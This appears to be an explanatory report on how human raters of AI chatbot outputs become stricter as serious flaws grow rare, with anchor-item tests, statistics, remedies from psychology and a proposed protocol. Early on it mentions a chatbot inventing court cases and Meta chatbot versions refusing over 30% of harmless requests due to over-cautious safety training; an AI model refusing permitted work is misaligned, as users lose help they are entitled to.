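Raters may be right to lower their flaw threshold when a system improves. A lawyer whose chatbot invents court cases has little reason to care about its stiff phrasing. Once she can rely on the citations and pastes whole paragraphs into her letters, she has to spend time fixing the phrasing. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that a measure of users' current satisfaction should reflect any rise in their needs.

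A lower threshold can also direct effort towards trivial flaws. Among 10,000 answers from the improved chatbot, the rater would flag about 1,590, of which only 13 or 14 would have a severity above 2. A team that gave every flag equal attention would spend less than 1% of its time on the worst answers. Fixing one kind of flaw can also create another. Two early versions of Meta's chatbot refused more than 30% of harmless requests in internal tests, and Nie and colleagues link such refusals to over-cautious safety training.

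A team's work on stiff phrases may help users while its manager still concludes from the flat tally that the chatbot hasn't improved.

A company could test whether the newly flagged flaws matter by removing them for a random half of its users and checking whether those users finish their tasks faster or make fewer corrections. Nie and colleagues ran week-long randomised tests of this kind, but they measured engagement. Engagement is a suitable measure for a social chatbot but less so for a legal assistant, because people might spend longer with one when its answers are confusing.

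Timing could also help explain why raters became stricter. If the change began when lawyers started using the chatbot, the new use may be the reason. The rarity of serious flaws becomes a more likely explanation if raters became stricter within days of a model update, while the users and their tasks stayed the same.

The company could also mix some of the mildly flawed answers into a batch with many serious errors. If raters stopped flagging the mild flaws, that would show that their objections depend on what else they have seen, so the manager can't compare flag counts from batches with different shares of serious errors. The objections could still be valid, just as an injury can need treatment even when a doctor in a crowded emergency room ignores it.

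## How can a shift be detected, and what reduces it?

A company can detect a shift by having its raters judge old outputs again, mixed in with new ones without warning. Several measures might reduce a shift, but psychologists have tested most of them only on dots, medical images or X-rayed luggage. Some of these measures counter one prevalence effect by strengthening the other.

### Rating old outputs again

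A shift becomes visible only when the same raters judge the same outputs twice and most of their changed verdicts go in one direction. Checking single labels won't reveal it, because a stricter verdict on a needless caveat can be as reasonable as the old one. The repeated outputs are called anchor items, and raters shouldn't know which ones they are, because they might then read them more carefully or try to recall their earlier verdicts.

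*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one annotator who scored AI-generated images and rescored some of them six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most of the changed scores moved by only one level. The overall spread of scores also shifted a little, which the paper attributes to chance. However, detecting drift requires knowing whether the changed scores mostly went up or down, and kappa doesn't show this.

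If a company picks as anchors only answers that its raters passed the first time, every changed verdict will be a new flag, and ordinary inconsistency will look like a falling threshold. Choosing anchors by a separate panel's scores for the severity of their flaws is safer.

Most anchors should be of medium severity. In the numerical model of the improved chatbot, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 changed the verdict on 4.4% of answers, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about 13 answers whose verdict changed. But if the flag rate on hand-picked anchors rises by 7 percentage points, that does not mean the rate on ordinary answers also rose by 7 points.

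### A worked test

Suppose a rater flags 48 of 300 anchors (16%). Six months later she judges the same anchors and flags 69 (23%).

If the two sets of judgements came from unrelated answers, the standard error of this rise would be

√(0.16 × 0.84/300 + 0.23 × 0.77/300) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 13.3 points, so the threshold might have moved a lot or hardly at all.

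But this calculation doesn't account for the fact that she judged the same answers both times. Much of its uncertainty comes from the possibility that one set of answers was worse than the other by chance, which can't happen here. A paired test uses only the answers on which she changed her mind. Suppose her verdicts were as follows.

| | Flagged later | Passed later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first | 39 | 9 | 48 |
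| Passed at first | 30 | 222 | 252 |
| Total | 69 | 231 | 300 |

She changed 39 verdicts, 30 towards flagging and 9 away from it. If her standard had stayed the same and she was merely inconsistent, about half the changes should have gone each way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 9 is then about 1 in 1,000. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.) The standard error of the rise is

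√(30 + 9 − 21²/300)/300 ≈ 0.020,

where 21 is the difference between 30 and 9. The interval shrinks to between 3 and 11 points.

Pairing helps more when the rater is more consistent. If her second verdicts were independent of her first, she would have changed about 95 of them, and the paired standard error would be 3.2 points, the same as without pairing.

If there are several raters, the company should calculate the rise for each one before averaging. Otherwise, one rater who has become much stricter could make it look as if the whole team had.

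### Fitting a curve for each period

The paired test shows that the rater flags more, but not whether her threshold fell or she became worse at telling mild flaws from severe ones. For that, the company can fit a response curve to each period's judgements of the anchors. A suitable formula is

share flagged = (1 − m)/(1 + e^(−k(s − t))).

Here s is the panel's severity rating for an answer, from 1 to 10, and t is the rater's threshold. The slope k is how steeply her flagging rises with severity, and m is the share of flaws she misses regardless of severity. The curve includes m because people can miss even obvious targets when targets are rare, as Lyu and colleagues found with the bluest dots.

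The table starts from the rater who flagged half of the defects at severity 5 and changes one number at a time. The last row assumes equal numbers of anchors at the five severities.

| Severity | At first (t = 5, k = 1.1, m = 0) | Lower threshold (t = 3) | Lower sensitivity (k = 0.55) | More misses (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 40% |
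| 7 | 90% | 99% | 75% | 72% |
| 9 | 99% | 100% | 90% | 79% |
| All anchors | 50% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

A lower threshold moves the whole curve to the left. Lower sensitivity flattens it, so the rater flags more mild flaws and fewer severe ones while her total number of flags stays the same. If she misses a fifth of the flaws at every severity, the top of the curve drops.

The company should fit a separate curve for each rater. If half of a team became stricter and the other half didn't, the team's average curve would flatten, and a manager might conclude that the raters had lost sensitivity.

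A curve can also move to the left because a rater reads more closely and notices small flaws that she would have flagged earlier if she had seen them. To check this, the company could highlight the doubtful passage in some of the anchors in both periods and ask only whether it is a flaw. If she flags more of the highlighted passages in the later period, closer reading can't be the whole reason, because she didn't have to find them in either period.

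None of this shows why a threshold moved. A rater may have become stricter about stock phrases because reading a thousand of them was annoying, rather than because serious flaws became rare. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* suggests studying the effect of exposure by starting new annotators with short sessions, to collect judgements before they have seen too much, or by varying how many examples they see before the items that count. To test whether rarity moved the threshold, a company would have to change how common serious flaws are for some raters and not for others.

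### Problems with anchor items

Raters who see an answer again may remember it and repeat their earlier verdict, which would hide a shift. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, many images appeared more than once, and an analysis of only the repeated images showed the same pattern as the full data. But blood cells look much alike, and an unusual chatbot answer is easier to remember. Leaving longer gaps between repeats and using each anchor only twice both reduce this problem.

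Raters may also recognise old answers by their style or by mentions of old news, and may then judge them more kindly or more harshly than new ones.

Staff turnover is a bigger problem, because a new rater has no earlier verdicts to compare and may have a very different threshold from the person she replaces. The paired test should therefore include only raters who judged the anchors both times. But the raters who stayed may differ from those who left, so the company should also have new raters judge the anchors when they start.

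Adding old flawed answers also changes the prevalence that the raters experience. Suppose they judge 1,000 new answers a week, of which 20 have serious flaws. If the company adds 100 anchors and 30 of them have serious flaws, the share with serious flaws rises from 2% to 4.5%. That might partly undo the shift that the anchors were supposed to measure. If only 5 of the anchors have serious flaws, the share rises to 2.3%, but the company learns little about how the raters treat serious flaws.

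Spacing the anchors out also helps. Wolfe describes a search experiment in which people's criterion seemed to depend on the last two or three dozen trials. If raters of AI outputs behave similarly, a cluster of severe anchors would affect their judgement of the next few dozen answers.

### Which remedies have psychologists tested?

No study seems to have tested whether any of these remedies reduces a shift in raters' thresholds caused by flaws becoming rare in AI outputs. The table lists the closest evidence.

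| Remedy | Against concept change | Against the low-prevalence effect | With raters of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and instructions | Tested on dots, did not prevent it | Announcing a low rate can cause it | No known test |
| Payment | A prize reduced it with dots | Reward reduced it in search | No known test |
| Feedback after each judgement | Stops or reverses it | Makes it stronger | No known test |
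| More severe cases | Reduced or eliminated it | No known test | No known test |
| Seeded flaws | No known test | Airports use them, but the benefit is hard to measure | Used to catch careless raters |
| Short retraining with many targets | No known test | Made people readier to report targets | No known test |
| Fixed examples | Made no difference with dots | Did not prevent it with blood cells | No known test against drift |
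| Side-by-side comparison | No direct test | No known test | Indirect evidence from Chatbot Arena |

### Warnings, instructions and payment

In the 2018 experiments, neither a warning that blue dots would become rarer nor a request for consistency prevented the shift, though the chance of a prize seems to have reduced it. The experiments did not try telling people which way their standards were likely to drift, but a company could tell its raters this. It would cost almost nothing, but raters who try to correct for a drift they can't notice might overcorrect.

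Telling raters how common flaws are is riskier. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an experiment in which three groups of radiologists were given different information about how common abnormalities were before viewing the same chest X-rays. The information led them to correctly clear fewer normal X-rays but did not significantly change how many abnormalities they found.

Small differences in wording can also affect error rates. In a search experiment that Wolfe describes, every display contained a target. People made more errors when the instructions mentioned "up to two" targets than when they mentioned "one or two", because "up to two" allowed for none. A company that rewrites its instructions when it introduces a new model may therefore accidentally change the number of flags.

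*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect. The obvious equivalent for AI outputs would be a bonus for each flaw found. This might reduce missed errors, but it would also give raters a reason to flag trivial ones. A bonus for rating anchors consistently would avoid this problem, but it would reward raters for remembering their old answers.

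### Feedback

Feedback after every judgement prevents the widening of a category more reliably than anything else psychologists have tried, but it tends to overcorrect, so that raters miss targets. It also makes raters' judgements more alike. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study differed in what they called blue when they got no feedback, but had similar response curves when they did.

Complete feedback is rarely possible, because a company that already knew the right verdict on every answer wouldn't need raters. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest giving feedback on a limited number of cases where the right verdict is known, but they point out that nobody knows how well this works.

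Some researchers have deliberately skewed the feedback. In one search experiment, people who were falsely told that they had missed targets found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerating people's misses after each block made them too ready to report cancer. Lyu and colleagues doubt that false feedback is ethical. They also doubt that it would keep working, because people stop trusting information they know is unreliable.

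A rater might overcorrect less with a weekly report than with instant corrections. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that delayed feedback disrupts implicit learning but not explicit learning, and they suggest that people may learn their caution about rare targets implicitly. If so, a rater could use a report to correct her standard deliberately without also becoming more cautious by habit. This is speculative, and the report would have to cover severe and mild flaws separately, since she may be too lenient about severe flaws and too strict about mild ones.

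### Keeping severe flaws in view

Levari's 2022 experiments with a stretched scale suggest that more severe examples should raise a rater's threshold again.

A company could show raters a few very bad old answers before each session. However, Levari changed the items that people judged, and a reminder that nobody has to judge may have less effect. Range-frequency theory also predicts that a reminder would only partly work. In the earlier example, where range and rank counted equally, the threshold fell from 50 to 25 once all flaws above 50 had disappeared and the rater had forgotten them. If the reminder restores the top of her range to 100 but leaves the ranks as they are, a flaw of severity x has a judgement value of

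J = 0.5 × (x/100) + 0.5 × (x/50) = 0.015x.

This reaches 0.5 at a severity of about 33, so the reminder would undo only a third of the drop.

Reducing a shift can also be a mistake if the shift was warranted. For example, if users now depend on the chatbot for finished letters, a rater should be stricter than before, and reminding her of last year's worst outputs would make her too lenient.

### Seeding known flaws

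Airports try to keep screeners alert with threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether she caught it. This raises the share of bags that seem to contain a weapon and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. An airport can easily count how many projected weapons its screeners catch, but showing that they also catch more real ones is much harder, because a screener who misses a real weapon will probably never find out, as Wolfe notes.

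The breast-screening study suggests that adding known cases is not enough by itself, because the radiologists still missed many of the cancers that the researchers had added to their ordinary work. But the researchers added these cases to measure misses rather than prevent them, and gave no immediate feedback.

A company could seed flaws into AI outputs by inserting a wrong sum or an invented source into sound answers. Because it knows where these flaws are, it can calculate a hit rate for serious errors and give raters immediate feedback.

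The extra work depends on how common the company wants serious flaws to be. If 20 of 1,000 answers have one, adding 89 seeded answers raises the share from 2% to 10%. Raising it to 50% takes 960, which nearly doubles the work. The company must also keep the seeded answers out of the flag count and the training data, or it will measure and train on errors that its chatbot never made.

Seeding might also reduce concept change, since a category should widen less if its instances stay common. But feedback on the seeded flaws could make raters more cautious in general, or teach them to look only for the kinds of error the company tends to insert.

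### Short retraining

Making flaws common for a few minutes takes less work than keeping them common all day. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Wolfe's group, including one from 2013 with newly trained airport screeners, in which people mostly searched for rare targets without feedback but occasionally did short blocks with many targets and feedback. These blocks made them more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again.

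In Wolfe's study of skin lesions, the after-effects of feedback lasted more than a day, and their direction depended on how common melanomas had been in the earlier block. Wolfe infers that the criterion would not shift at some proportion of targets, but nobody has yet established that proportion.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a block with many targets and feedback might hold the criterion steady against both prevalence effects. This is untested for concept change, and it could make the problem worse, because such a block makes raters readier to flag, and a rater whose threshold has dropped too far already flags too much.

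It may therefore be better to retrain raters of AI outputs on one kind of flaw at a time. A block with many wrong sums and invented sources could make them more alert to serious errors, while a block with few real tone problems, and feedback on false alarms, could make them less fussy about style. Wolfe leaves open whether the effect carries over to a different task or from training to real work, so a company would have to check that raters trained to catch wrong sums don't become fussier about everything else too.

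### Fixed examples and comparisons

Many rating guidelines include an example for each grade of severity. Such examples should help new raters, but there is little evidence that they stop drift. People who judged dots or invented shapes without feedback widened the rare category even when they had examples.

Raters may learn more about where the border between two grades is from an example on each side of it than from clear examples, since they rarely disagree about clear cases. They should also be able to look at the examples while they work, so that they don't have to rely on memory.

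A result with language models gives some support to using examples. When GPT-6 models had only a definition to help them find straw men in research papers, their kappa with one human coder was 0.14 to 0.17. With examples coded by people, it rose to 0.27. The examples seem to have conveyed something about the coder's standard that the definition didn't, but agreement was still low, and the test didn't measure drift over time.

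Raters don't need a threshold to choose the better of two answers, which may be why Chatbot Arena voters' choices between unchanged models showed no trend in 2024 even as rejections rose. To find out whether answers are good enough, a company could have raters compare each new answer with an old one that a panel considers just acceptable. The old answer would then serve as a fixed threshold.

This means more reading, and comparisons may not be stable either, since Mühlbauer found that the mix of colours changed how similar the colours seemed.

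### A proposed protocol

The following proposal is for a team of about ten raters. As far as is known, nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are starting points.

1. **Choose the anchors.** Before a new model arrives, have a separate panel rank several hundred old answers by severity. Pick 100, mostly of middling severity and with about five serious flaws, and save the panel's scores so that nobody adjusts them later.
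2. **Collect the first verdicts.** Give every rater all 100 anchors, about one for every 20 ordinary answers. Remove dates and model names, and highlight the doubtful passage in half of them. This adds about 5% to the work.
3. **Repeat after the change.** Once the raters have worked with the new model for a few months, give them the same anchors in a new order, with the same passages highlighted. Don't give feedback on anchors at any point, because raters would learn the answers.
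4. **Count changes in both directions.** Calculate each rater's rise in flags and then the team's average. If a rater changes 13% of her verdicts, as in the worked example, the standard error for her alone is about 3.5 points, so don't draw conclusions about individuals from small shifts.
5. **Fit the curves.** Check whether the threshold, the steepness or the share of missed severe flaws has changed, and whether highlighted passages show the same shift as the others.
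6. **Apply a rule set in advance.** For example, if the team's average has moved by more than 5 points and the interval excludes zero, stop comparing the old and new flag counts. Have the current raters judge random samples from both models in the same weeks, in mixed order, and compare those results.
7. **Test a remedy on half the team.** Assign raters to it at random and use a new set of anchors to compare the two halves. Seed some serious errors for both halves as well, to make sure that a remedy for fussiness doesn't lead raters to miss more of what matters.
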